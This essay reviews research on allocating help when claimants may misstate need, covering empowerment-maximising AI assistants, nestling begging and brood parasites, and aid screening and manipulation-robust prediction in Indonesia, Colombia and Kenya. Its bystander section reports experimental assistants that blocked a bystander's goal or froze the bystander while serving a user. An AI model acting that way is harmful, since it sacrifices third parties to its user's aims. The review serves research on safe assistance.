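Empowerment counts options that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals and three steps. One control panel has seven switches that don't help with any of the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. Another panel lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 possible outcomes, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the panel of useless switches.

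Some goals also require people to give up options. Myers and colleagues note that parents have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure based on what people could achieve:

power = log₂ [sum over possible goals of (chance of reaching the goal)^*ζ*]

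Heitzig and Potham suggest *ζ* = 2, which makes unreliable options count for less. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits, as before. The assistant doesn't need to know which goal a person has, but it needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal. The paper is theoretical, and they leave tests of the approach to later work.

### Why looking weak can still pay

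An assistant that ignores pleas and stated goals cannot be fooled by false ones. But it still needs to estimate what each partner can already do, and a partner may be able to influence that estimate.

Suppose a robot has time to help one of two people. Partner A can reach 4 cells and could reach 16 with help. Partner B can reach 16 and could reach 32 with help. Twelve of B's 16 cells lie behind a light door that B can open but leaves shut while the robot watches. If the robot estimates ability from behaviour, it concludes that B can reach only 4 cells.

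| | Cells before help | Cells after help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 4 | 16 | 2 bits |
| Partner B, in fact | 16 | 32 | 1 bit |
| Partner B, as it appears | 4 | 32 | 3 bits |

The robot now helps B instead of A. B gains 1 bit and A misses out on 2.

The trick requires B to stay within 4 cells while the robot watches, giving up 2 bits for that time. If B values its options in proportion to bits, it gains overall when the help lasts more than twice as long as the watching. B may lose nothing if it has no reason to go through the door.

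This is an argument, not an experimental result. Neither Du and colleagues nor Myers and colleagues made partners compete for an assistant's help, so their partners had no such reason to hide an ability.

For the trick to work, B must walk through doors that others open but never open one itself. If B never moved, a robot using effective empowerment might predict that B wouldn't use the extra cells, and so find no gain in helping.

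If the robot knows which moves B's body allows and how heavy the door is, B can't exploit it this way, because the robot can count every cell B could reach, whatever B chooses to do. The robot in Du and colleagues' grid worked this way, assuming the person could move into any free neighbouring cell. Such a robot also has little reason to open the light door for B, because B's 16 cells already include those behind it. The calculation must cover enough steps for B to open the door and walk through.

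The model has to fit the individual, though. If B has arthritis and really can't open the door, a robot that assumes normal strength will assume B can reach 16 cells, and its estimate of the gain from helping will be 2 bits too low. That could lead to an exclusion error. The robot could correct its model by watching B, but then B's behaviour would again affect how much help B gets.

A physical model is of little use for judging mental skills. A novice and an expert can both physically type any program, and with 64 symbols to choose from, ten keystrokes allow 60 bits for either of them. The assistant has to look at what they write to find out which of them can write a working program, and the expert can write badly on purpose.

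Favouring people with less power can make the problem worse. Heitzig and Potham combine individual power into a group score that gives the least powerful the most weight. In the simplest case, their inequality-aversion parameter *ξ* is 1 and each person can reach any of their *k* cells with certainty. Maximising the present score then means minimising the sum of 1/*k* across people.

Suppose help quadruples the recipient's number of cells. Helping A takes it from 4 cells to 16 and lowers the sum by 0.19. B actually has 16 cells, so helping B takes it to 64 and lowers the sum by only 0.05. But if B appears to have just 2 cells, going from 2 to 8 seems to lower the sum by 0.38, and B gets the help. An assistant that added up bits would count a gain of 2 bits for either partner, however weak B looked. The group score also covers everyone the assistant counts as a person, so an online helper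 would have to keep out false accounts that appear to have very few options.

Looking incompetent can backfire, however. Heitzig and Potham calculate how many options their assistant would offer to someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. The best number is about

(*e*^*β* − 1) / (*ζ* − 1)

where a higher *β* means a more reliable chooser. With *ζ* = 2, a person with *β* = 2 gets about six options, while one with *β* = 1 gets about two. Someone who makes mistakes on purpose would end up with less choice.

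Heitzig and Potham's model of human behaviour can include how people react to the robot's past actions. But it doesn't assume that people work out the best response to the robot's strategy, as a skilled exploiter would. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say their mathematical guarantees apply to real people only as far as the model of those people is accurate.

### Effects on bystanders

An assistant that gives one person more options can take options away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call this *bystander disempowerment* in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Their assistant serves one user and has no instructions about the bystander, whereas the robots in multi-principal assistance games serve several people.

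The researchers generated 400 random layouts of walls, boxes and goals on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four types of assistant. They trained one version of each assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander was worse off.

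| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the round. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there.

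The largest difference between the two objectives came when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moved randomly, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, alongside the user's. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Counting the bystander's empowerment also makes the bystander a partner, who might then gain by looking weak. The experiments can't show whether this would happen, because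 neither the user nor the bystander changed strategy in response to the assistant.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Having options is different from being well off, and a helper may care more about the second. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, describe software agents that judge how others are doing without asking them. Each agent learns from its own experience how rewarding different events are. If eating an apple brings it a reward of 1, it credits any other agent that it sees eating an apple with 1 as well. It keeps a running total for everyone and uses the totals in a standard formula for concern about others. One version, based on *inequity aversion*, is

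own reward − *α* × (average amount by which others are ahead) − *β* × (average amount by which it is ahead)

where *α* and *β* set how much the agent dislikes being behind or ahead.

The researchers tested the method in three games. In Escape Room, some agents must take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever so that others can leave and collect 10. Agents that maximized only their own reward never learned to pull it. The best of the new agents reached the highest possible total, 17 for a group of five, but the same members of the group took the penalty every time.

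In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. The most productive group of five, whose members could see one another's true rewards, collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest member got almost nothing and two members did 96% of the cleaning. The best inequity-averse group using the new method collected about 12% fewer apples but shared both the apples and the work almost equally.

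In Commons Harvest, agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more can grow. Agents using the best version of the new method harvested twice as much as selfish agents, but agents that could see true rewards harvested even more. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, inequity aversion stopped working when agents could see only part of the map around each other.

An agent of this kind receives no reports, so it can't be fooled by a false one, but it could misjudge someone who hides what they have. Suppose *β* is 0.5 and an agent with 10 apples sees the only other agent eat 4. Its penalty for being ahead is 0.5 × 6 = 3. If the other agent has secretly eaten 6 more, the penalty should be zero.

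Mohamed and colleagues did not test deception. Their agents exchanged no messages, and during training each one received the others' observations and actions, so none could eat in secret.

The method can also miss a need that the helper doesn't share. In another Clean Up test, two of the five agents valued each apple at 2 instead of 1. An agent that valued apples at 1 couldn't learn this by watching them eat. Those two agents ended up with about as many apples as everyone else, but the same was true in groups that could see true rewards.

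## Begging in young animals: how honest are real signals of need?

Many times an hour, parent birds have to decide which chick most needs help. Several chicks stretch, gape and call at once, and the parent usually has only one item of food. It can't see which chick is hungriest, so it relies on their begging and on cues such as size and position in the nest.

Nestlings also suit experiments. Researchers can withhold food for an hour or feed chicks by hand, so they know roughly how hungry each chick is. They can also make chicks beg for longer or play recorded calls.

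In this research, begging is honest to the extent that it tracks need, so a well-fed chick that begs hard is dishonest even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Chicks adjust their begging from moment to moment, but natural selection has shaped how they do it. The experiments can therefore show how closely a signal tracks need when helpers reward it and claimants compete, but not how often a person who understands the rules would choose to lie.

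### Hungry chicks and their neighbours

In *Size matters but hunger prevails*, Fresneau, Iserbyt and colleagues (2018) studied 30 blue tit nests near Antwerp. They removed either the two heaviest or the two lightest chicks from each nest and kept them without food for 90 minutes, with foster chicks in their place. Once returned, each hungry pair begged for a combined 4.5 seconds per parental visit, compared with 2.4 seconds in the control period. The hungry pair got the food on 66% of visits, and the pair at the other end of the weight range got it on 12%.

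That second pair had not missed any extra meals, but its begging also rose, to 3.5 seconds. The share of visits on which it received food did not rise above the earlier 14%. Earlier studies of barn owls and barn swallows had found that less needy chicks hold back when a sibling is hungry. Fresneau and colleagues suggest that holding back is less worthwhile in blue tit broods, which had 8 to 14 chicks in this study. A blue tit's begging therefore depends on its neighbours' hunger as well as its own.

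Caro, Griffin and colleagues (2016) report in *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* that parents ignore begging chicks in a quarter of the species studied. In some species, parents feed the biggest chicks first, even though smaller ones beg more.

### Does extra begging harm a chick?

Older versions of signalling theory held that begging could be honest only if it harmed the chick, and biologists have spent decades looking for that harm. Two careful experiments reached opposite results, although the biologist Tomás Redondo worked on both.

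In *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs*, Moreno-Rueda and Redondo (2012) took 24 southern shrike chicks from eight nests, three siblings of similar weight from each. They fed the chicks every hour for a day. One sibling in each trio got food as soon as it opened its beak, while the other two had to beg for about half a minute first. One of those two also received extra food. To test the chicks' immune systems, the researchers injected a harmless protein into the skin of the wing and measured the swelling a day later, since more swelling indicates a stronger immune response.

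| Average per shrike chick | Little begging, normal food | More begging, normal food | More begging, extra food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begging per hour | 2.1 seconds | 30.3 seconds | 28.0 seconds |
| Food eaten | 8.9 g | 8.1 g | 10.5 g |
| Weight gained | 3.4 g | 3.2 g | 4.8 g |
| Swelling | 1.13 mm | 0.73 mm | 0.77 mm |

The chicks that begged more had an immune response about a third weaker. Extra food helped them put on weight but didn't restore the response.

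For the second experiment, *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of sibling spotless starling chicks, 58 chicks from 29 nests, over two days with 12 feeding sessions a day. One chick in each pair got food as soon as it gaped, and the other had to keep begging for 30 seconds longer in each trial. The first group begged for 26.5 seconds an hour and the second for 97, but both ate almost exactly the same amount. The researchers measured weight, a stress hormone, seven markers of immune function and five of oxidative stress, which is chemical damage from reactive molecules in the body. None of the 14 measures differed significantly between the groups.

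Parejo-Pulido and colleagues think stress may explain the earlier results. In the shrike experiment, the chicks that begged more also heard more whistles and felt more touches on the beak, which could have weakened their immune response even if begging itself was harmless. In the starling experiment, siblings travelled together and heard the same recorded call, and their stress hormone levels did not differ. They also warn that people who know which treatment each chick had may be biased when measuring swelling. This objection doesn't apply to the shrike study, because the person measuring did not know.

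The two experiments also tested different amounts of begging. The shrikes that begged "more" begged for about as long as the starlings that begged "little". If the harm comes from the first half-minute of begging each hour and then levels off, both results could be right. But harm that levels off would do little to keep chicks from begging harder if they already beg.

Food may matter too. The shrikes on normal rations received about 90% of their estimated daily requirement, while the starlings received all of theirs. In an earlier shrike experiment with poorer food, extra begging also slowed growth.

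The starling study is the better guide for well-fed chicks because it was larger, used more measures and controlled for stress. It doesn't rule out a small effect, since the margin of error for its swelling test allows a difference of up to 0.27 mm, compared with 0.40 mm in the shrikes. It also couldn't measure the harm from a truly false signal, because full chicks won't beg voluntarily. According to signalling theory, that harm matters most for honesty.

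### How much a parent can learn from begging

Knowing whether begging is harmful doesn't establish how much parents can learn from it. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) measured this information directly in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*. They filmed 24 wild broods of spotless starlings and analysed 934 feedings. For each feeding, they noted which chicks begged first and scored posture from 0 (no begging) to 4 (fully stretched, sometimes with flapping wings).

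They then calculated how much a parent's uncertainty about the time since a chick's last meal would fall if the parent watched the chicks. This is the same kind of calculation, in bits, that underlies empowerment. Posture reduced the uncertainty by 2.4–2.6%, the order of begging by 0.4–0.7%, and the two together by 3.3–4.1%.

Hungrier chicks beg harder. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido list 33 earlier results on hunger and the intensity of posture, and 32 of them show this trend. But a chick's posture is a surprisingly poor guide to how hungry it is, because in the wild broods, the hunger levels that went with any two postures overlapped by 76% on average.

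A laboratory test gives a clearer picture. The researchers tested chicks 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal, and the chicks stretched fully in 19%, 36% and 48% of displays. Suppose a parent thinks all three delays equally likely and then sees a full stretch. The chance that the chick has waited 90 minutes is

48 / (19 + 36 + 48) = 47%

The chance that it has waited only 30 minutes is 18%. The signal helps a parent do better than a one-in-three guess, but a parent that always assumed 90 minutes would still be wrong more than half the time.

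Chicks also call, and biologists have often assumed that each extra component of the display adds information. To test this, Redondo and Parejo-Pulido trained a program to guess a chick's hunger from up to 14 components, adding them in the order a parent could notice them. The first two, how quickly the chick reacted and how far it stretched, greatly improved accuracy. The rate and pitch of the calls and most other components added little, because they largely repeated information from earlier components.

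The total length of the display did improve the guesses again. But laboratory displays lasted about 13 seconds, while wild parents handed over the food after about 4 seconds on average. Parents therefore can't use the total length to guide that feeding, although it could affect how soon they return with more.

One calculation probably greatly overstates how much uncertainty some measures of duration removed in the laboratory, putting it between 42% and nearly 100%. It sorted about 300 displays into as many as 100 classes, and with so few displays in each class, almost any measure looks informative. Hunger explained no more than 6.4% of the variation in most of those measures.

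Redondo and Parejo-Pulido conclude that begging is a partly pooled signal, in which chicks at several levels of hunger behave alike. It distinguishes very hungry chicks from recently fed ones but gives little information about those in between. They also suggest that begging may serve mainly to attract attention. Starling parents favoured chicks that begged first, heavier chicks and chicks in good positions.

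A coarse signal may be enough for these parents. They made only one feeding on 93.5% of visits, so they had to pick a hungry chick but didn't need to know exactly how hungry it was. The figures from the wild may also understate what begging can convey, because the team filmed during the morning rush, when each chick ate about every 17 minutes and few were very hungry.

### Siblings present and future

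The zoologist Shana Caro and colleagues compared begging across 60 bird species, using 108 studies. They defined honesty as how closely begging matched a chick's long-term need, rather than the time since its last meal. Oxford University's *Young birds less honest when competing against siblings* (2016) reports that begging was less honest when chicks competed with siblings and when their parents were likely to breed again. The most honest species tended to be long-lived seabirds that keep one mate, such as albatrosses. Blackbirds and great tits, which raise larger broods and often change mates, were among the least honest.

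This comparison can't prove that competition causes dishonesty, because albatrosses and great tits differ in many other ways. But even the main critics of Caro's study accept the result, and it fits the blue tit experiment, in which chicks begged more when their neighbours were hungrier.

Their dispute is about relatedness. Caro and colleagues also found that chicks begged less honestly where parents were likely to die or "divorce" (change partners between breeding seasons). Future young would then be only half-siblings, so a chick would have less reason to leave food for them.

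Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, objected that divorced parents produce two families of half-siblings, which together should matter as much to the chick as one family of full siblings. When the researchers dropped divorce from the analysis and looked only at whether both parents were likely to survive, they found no effect on honesty across 63 species.

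Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019), in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness*, replied that this counts siblings the chick did nothing to help. Suppose a chick begs less and so leaves each parent with an extra benefit *B* to pass on to later young. A chick's relatedness is 0.5 to full siblings and 0.25 to half-siblings, so its restraint is worth

- 2*B* × 0.5 = *B* if the parents stay together
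- 2*B* × 0.25 = 0.5*B* if they separate

Divorce creates a second family but no extra food, so the value of restraint falls by half. In Levin and colleagues' simple two-year model, the share of its parents' resources that a chick does best to take is

8 / (3(4 − *d*))

where *d* is the chance of divorce. The share rises from two-thirds when parents always stay together to eight-ninths when they always separate.

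Levin and colleagues have the stronger theoretical argument, but the evidence for it is less secure. By their own account, a parent's death should weaken restraint even more than divorce, because only the surviving parent can pass on its *B*. Bebbington and Kingma found no sign of this. Levin and colleagues respond that death may have more complicated effects, and that divorce still had an effect in a smaller analysis that accounted for its benefits to the parents. That analysis covered only 15 species, and its result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048).

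In *Begging intensity of nestling birds varies with sibling relatedness*, Briskie, Naugler and Leech found results consistent with chicks begging more intensely when their nestmates are less closely related. More intense begging is not necessarily dishonest, since all the chicks may beg harder while still begging in proportion to their hunger.

### Chicks that beg from strangers

Brood parasites, birds that lay their eggs in the nests of other species, are a more extreme case because their chicks have no genetic stake in the parents that feed them. A common cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs or young out of the nest and then needs as much food as a whole brood of reed warblers.

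Nick Davies and colleagues studied how the cuckoo chick gets its food. In an experiment reported in 1998, they replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick about the size of a cuckoo chick. The foster parents brought these chicks much less food than they brought a cuckoo, so size was not the explanation. The researchers then put a loudspeaker beside the chick and played the calls of either a cuckoo or a whole warbler brood. With either recording, the parents brought as much food as they would for a cuckoo.

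A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a brood about 3.6 times, while a single cuckoo chick calls 5.6 times. This resembles a Sybil attack, because one claimant sounds like several. Hodgson's hawk-cuckoo chicks also exaggerate their number visually, with patches of skin under their wings that look like extra open mouths. Host parents occasionally try to feed the patches.

The trick exploits a rule that normally serves parents well, to bring more food when they hear more begging. *An Experimental Test of the Information Model for Negotiation of Biparental Care* reports that recorded begging calls also made birds feed their own young more often, at all three stages of growth tested.

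The parents' own chicks have less to gain from calling like a whole brood. In a brood of four, a chick that called faster would make all the extra effort but share the extra food with three others. The cuckoo chick is alone in the nest, so it gets all the extra food.

Exaggerated begging doesn't work on every host. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports a playback experiment with a species that cuckoos rarely use as a host. The cuckoo's begging calls led parents to provide less care.

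Not all parasites exaggerate, either. Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) found that shiny cowbird chicks begged harder than the rufous-bellied thrush chicks they compete with, yet were less successful at getting food from the adult thrushes. Brown-headed cowbirds did not beg significantly harder than yellow warbler chicks. When Rivers and colleagues (2013) had the same hosts raise cowbirds and red-winged blackbirds, a closely related nonparasitic species, the cowbirds begged no harder than the blackbirds. Being unrelated to the helper therefore isn't enough to predict how much a chick will exaggerate.

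## Aid programmes: field evidence on gaming and screening

An aid office rarely knows how much a household has to live on, because many poor families have no payslips or tax records. If it asked, people would have a reason to understate their income. Many governments therefore use a *proxy means test*, which estimates how poor a household is from things an official can check, such as what its roof is made of or whether it owns a motorbike.

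### Estimating poverty from possessions

In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) explain how the test works in PKH, an Indonesian programme that pays very poor families an average of $130 a year for up to six years. Statisticians use a survey of households' possessions and spending to work out how well each possession predicts spending per person in each district. Officials then ask other households about 30 questions on topics such as their walls, appliances, education and jobs. A household qualifies if its predicted spending is below the district's poverty line and it includes a pregnant woman or a child of the right age.

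Suppose a formula starts at $30 a month per person, adds $8 for a motorbike and subtracts $4 for an earth floor, and the cutoff is $32. A family with an earth floor and a motorbike scores $34 and gets nothing. Without the motorbike it would score $26 and qualify. The family could hide the motorbike, sell it, or persuade an official to record a lower score.

The test makes many mistakes even if nobody cheats. The Indonesian formulas explained only about half of the variation in spending. The very poorest households rarhad more than a 40% chance of passing, while some with about twice the target income still had a 5–10% chance. Alatas and colleagues tried many machine-learning methods, which improved the predictions only slightly. A well-off family on the beneficiary list may therefore have told the truth and passed by mistake.

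### How much people misreport

Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, in *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, tested whether asking households about their assets to allocate aid changes what they report or buy. In randomly selected provinces, the Indonesian government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to a census of 25 million households that it used to allocate aid. Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put the drop at 16%. The sample was 297,276 households, according to *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty.

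Actual television sales did not change, so people seem to have hidden televisions instead of going without them. The effect on reported ownership later faded, and asking about SIM cards changed neither reported nor actual ownership of them.

The 16% drop is relative, so the share of all households that hid a television was smaller than 16%. If 50 in every 100 would otherwise have reported a flat-screen television, 42 still did and 8 hid one. The follow-up survey was separate from the census, so lying in it probably brought no benefit, but some people may not have known it was separate or may have wanted to keep their story consistent. More people may have lied to the census itself, where the answer could affect their aid.

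Home visits give a more direct measure. In part of the PKH programme, officials interviewed applicants at a registration desk and then visited those who seemed poor enough, except for the 37% whom an earlier census had also found very poor. About a third of the households visited turned out not to qualify, which Alatas and colleagues attribute to substantial under-reporting of assets at the desk. The visits therefore removed about 20% of everyone who had passed the interview. The share of all applicants who lied could be quite different, because applicants who hid assets were more likely to pass and so to be visited.

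In Colombia, the people who ran the poverty test also manipulated it. The government interviewed households to give each a poverty score, which determined access to benefits such as health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that some local politicians timed the interviews around elections. Later, once local officials had the scoring formula, an unusual number of scores fell on the eligible side of the cutoff.

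Honest mistakes are an unlikely explanation for that pattern. If the cutoff is 50, about as many households should score 49 as 51, because their circumstances don't change abruptly at that point. Many scores at 49 and few at 51 suggest that someone has been adjusting the numbers. Camacho and Conover also found that some households' scores had been lowered directly. The jump was larger where races for mayor were closer, which suggests that politicians were trading benefits for votes.

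Björkegren and colleagues report that the manipulation amounted to 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget. They also quote anecdotes of families who hid their assets or borrowed children. Delegation solves the Samaritan's dilemma only if the delegate follows instructions, and a mayor in a close election has reasons not to follow them.

### Making people apply

A government can also let people decide whether the test is worth taking. Alatas and colleagues tried this in 400 Indonesian villages in 2011, when PKH was expanding into new areas.

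In 200 randomly chosen villages, the government followed its usual procedure of *automatic enrolment*. Officials took a list of households from an earlier poverty survey, added others that they or village leaders thought were poor, interviewed them at home and enrolled those who passed. In the other 200, households had to apply. They travelled to a registration site, usually no more than a few kilometres away, queued and answered the same questions. Officials then made the home visits described above.

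Applying cost an average of about $1.70 in travel and lost time. Even so, the poor were much more likely to apply. About 61% of households at the 5th percentile of spending applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile.

| | Automatic enrolment | Application required |
|---|---|---|
| Households interviewed | 35% | 38% |
| All households that got benefits | 4.3% | 3.65% |
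| Poorest 5% that got benefits | 7% | 16% |
| Richer half that got benefits | 2.5% | 1% |

Beneficiaries in the application villages spent 21% less per person than those in the other villages. That estimate comes from only 159 beneficiaries, and when the comparison is limited to villages in the same area, the difference falls to 11%, which could be due to chance. In a larger sample of about 900 beneficiaries, the difference is 18–19% with or without that limit, so the effect is probably real.

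The usual lists had missed many of the poorest households, and applying gave them a chance to qualify. The need to apply also kept out some richer families that would have qualified by mistake. Alatas and colleagues calculated that if officials had interviewed everyone at home, about as many very poor households would have missed out as in the application villages, but nearly twice as many other households would have received benefits. The families that didn't apply apparently knew something about their own finances that the formula didn't capture.

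The application procedure reduced exclusion errors, but most of the poorest households still received nothing. Out of every 100 households in the poorest 5%, the group the programme was for, roughly 39 did not apply, 45 applied and were rejected, and 16 received the money. Roughly 84 therefore missed out, compared with 93 under the existing system of automatic enrolment.

Some of these apparent errors may come from the survey, because spending varies from month to month and people remember it imperfectly. When the researchers surveyed the same households twice, three months apart, the results differed considerably. A household that looked very poor in one survey may therefore have been better off than it seemed, and the true exclusion rate could be lower than 84%.

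The procedure imposed costs of about $70,000 on households across the 200 villages, and 87% of this fell on people who received nothing. Administration added about $170,000. The total was around 3% of the benefits the programme would pay over six years. Automatic enrolment would have cost about $120,000 in total at national rates, almost all of it for administration.

### Why a longer journey didn't help

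According to the theory of ordeals, a heavier burden should deter the rich more because their time is worth more. To test this, Alatas and colleagues randomly placed some registration sites an average of 0.27 km from people's homes and others 1.88 km away. The closer sites raised the share of households that applied by 5.8 percentage points, but the extra applicants were no richer or poorer than the rest, so the longer journey had deterred rich and poor households roughly equally.

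In some villages, both husband and wife had to come to apply. This didn't reduce applications, perhaps because a letter from the neighbourhood head could excuse a spouse who was ill or working away. Among applicants, 28% brought such a letter.

Alatas and colleagues built a model of the decision to apply and fitted it to the data. In their model, about 80% of the gap in application rates between rich and poor comes from their different chances of passing the test, and about 20% from differences in what the trip costs them. A small burden is enough to put off a family that expects to fail, so making the burden larger mainly affects families that expect to pass, many of whom are poor.

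If only money mattered, very few people should have stayed at home. The trip cost $1.70 and the benefits came to about $780 over six years, so, ignoring the delay in payment, applying made sense for anyone with more than about a 0.2% chance of success. The model fits the data only with an added general reluctance to apply, which could include stigma or having other things to do.

The result also depended on what people knew. At village meetings before registration, facilitators stressed that the programme was for the very poor, gave examples of the questions and warned that officials would check the answers. If people had known nothing about the test, the rich would have had less reason to stay away.

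Much heavier burdens on applicants had mixed results in the model. Adding 6 km to the journey made little difference, because most people would take a motorbike or bus for about 70 cents. Making the queue six times longer raised the ratio of poor to non-poor application rates from 2.2 to 2.8, but people would have had to wait for about 17 hours, and some of the poor would have given up too. When long queues formed in a pilot study, villagers handed out numbers and went home until their turn came.

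### A formula that expects people to fake

A helper can base its decision on things that are hard to fake instead of adding a burden. Björkegren and colleagues developed a method for this and tested it in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. Their app recorded how people used their phones, much as lenders in Kenya do to decide who gets a loan. One fraudster had used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out such a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day.

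The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to fake. They recorded normal phone use during weeks without incentives. In other weeks, they randomly assigned people a payment for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A large response meant that the behaviour was easy to change.

In their model, faking *n* extra actions costs a person ½*cn*², so each further action is harder than the last. If the app pays *β* for each action, the person stops when the next one costs as much as it earns:

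*n* = *β* / *c*

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists estimates of *c* for more than 60 behaviours. For texts sent, *c* was about 0.035, so a payment of one cent per text would lead to roughly 29 extra texts a week. For calls made, *c* was 0.48, and the same payment per call would lead to only two extra calls. Incoming calls and texts were harder to fake than outgoing ones, and people found it much easier to send more texts than to change the average length of their calls.

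An ordinary formula chooses its weights to predict a trait, such as income, from people's normal behaviour. The new method chooses them to predict the trait from the behaviour people will switch to once the formula rewards it. With one behaviour, it minimises the average of

(*y* − *α* − *β*(*x* + *β*/*c*))²

Here *y* is the payment the person should get, *x* is their normal behaviour and *α* is a fixed amount. An ordinary formula leaves out *β*/*c*.

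Some people fake more than others, and those at the 90th percentile of faking ability found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th. The formula can therefore mistake a skilled faker for someone who really has the trait. If everyone faked equally, the researchers could correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every payment.

The table shows the two formulas for income, with weights in cents per action. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, limited each formula to three behaviours so that participants could understand it.

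| Behaviour | Difficulty of faking (*c*) | Ordinary weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

The new formula barely changes the weight on calls but cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters. A typical person is estimated to send about 11 fewer texts to look richer under the ordinary formula, and about three fewer under the new one. The method keeps some weight on texts because behaviour that people can fake may still carry information.

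In the final stage, the researchers offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a trait such as high income or high intelligence. Some saw the exact formula and a calculator that worked out their payment, while others knew only which trait the app rewarded. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) between what the app paid and what it should have paid, across all traits.

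| | Ordinary formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| People don't see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| People see the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Revealing the ordinary formula increased its error by 23%. The new formula, when revealed, had an error only 9.3% higher than the ordinary formula had when kept secret. When people could see the formulas, the new one was about 11% more accurate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the improvement was 5%, which could be due to chance.

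People who didn't see the formula guessed it badly, changing their behaviour in the wrong direction more often than the right one. Secrecy can therefore protect a formula for a while, but the fraudster with 30 SIM cards shows how it can fail.

Many companies respond to gaming by regularly updating their formulas. Björkegren and colleagues designed one simulation to show the danger of this approach. The formula never stabilised because people learned to game each new version, and the typical error remained more than ten times larger than under their method. Updating did better in simulations based on the Kenyan data, where it nearly matched their method after about four rounds but then got worse again.

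The results have limits for aid programmes. A formula that resists faking can still be inaccurate, and phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in these participants' incomes. The errors were about as large as the average payment. The participants were also trying to look rich or clever, not needy. To look poor under the income formula, they would have had to make fewer calls, and people responded less when the app penalised a behaviour than when it rewarded one. Faking poverty through phone use might therefore be harder than faking wealth.

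The 2025 and 2026 versions reanalyse the original experiment and do not add a trial in a real aid programme, but they suggest a cheaper way to set one up. The researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. According to the 2026 appendix, a formula based on these guesses would have an error of $3.64 for income if people could see it, compared with $3.88 for an ordinary formula and $3.59 for one based on the measured responses. The guesses did not improve the formula for intelligence.

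### Missing the poor or paying the wrong people

Kenya has since applied income prediction to its whole population. Its new health insurance scheme asks people dozens of questions about how they live and what they own, uses machine learning to predict their income, and charges them a percentage of the predicted amount. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes a system that shifted costs onto the poorest. The scheme gives people a reason to look poor, but the reported harm falls on those who look richer than they are, and catching more false answers from others would not lower their bills.

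Fraud also does not appear to be the main source of error in the Indonesian data. Only about one in five beneficiaries in the application villages belonged to the poorest 5%, compared with about one in twelve under automatic enrolment. Officials had checked most beneficiaries' assets at home, so many of those outside the poorest 5% probably qualified because the formula was imprecise. Stricter checks would catch hidden assets such as motorbikes, but would not help very poor families whom the formula excludes because of the type of roof they have.

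Even so, the argument for screening is strong when the budget is fixed. An equal split of the money spent in the application villages would have given each household about $4.75 a year. The actual procedure gave the poorest 5% an average of about $21 each, counting the 84% of them who got nothing. Saving the administrative cost of screening would have added only about 11 cents a year to each equal share.

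A few families got $130 and most got nothing, which the averages don't show. Even so, equal shares would probably not do more for the poorest as a group. A small sum may do more good per dollar than a large one, since a family spends it on its most urgent needs, but for equal shares to do more, the first $4.75 would have to be worth about five times as much per dollar as the rest of the grant. That seems unlikely when the full grant is only a small part of a family's budget.

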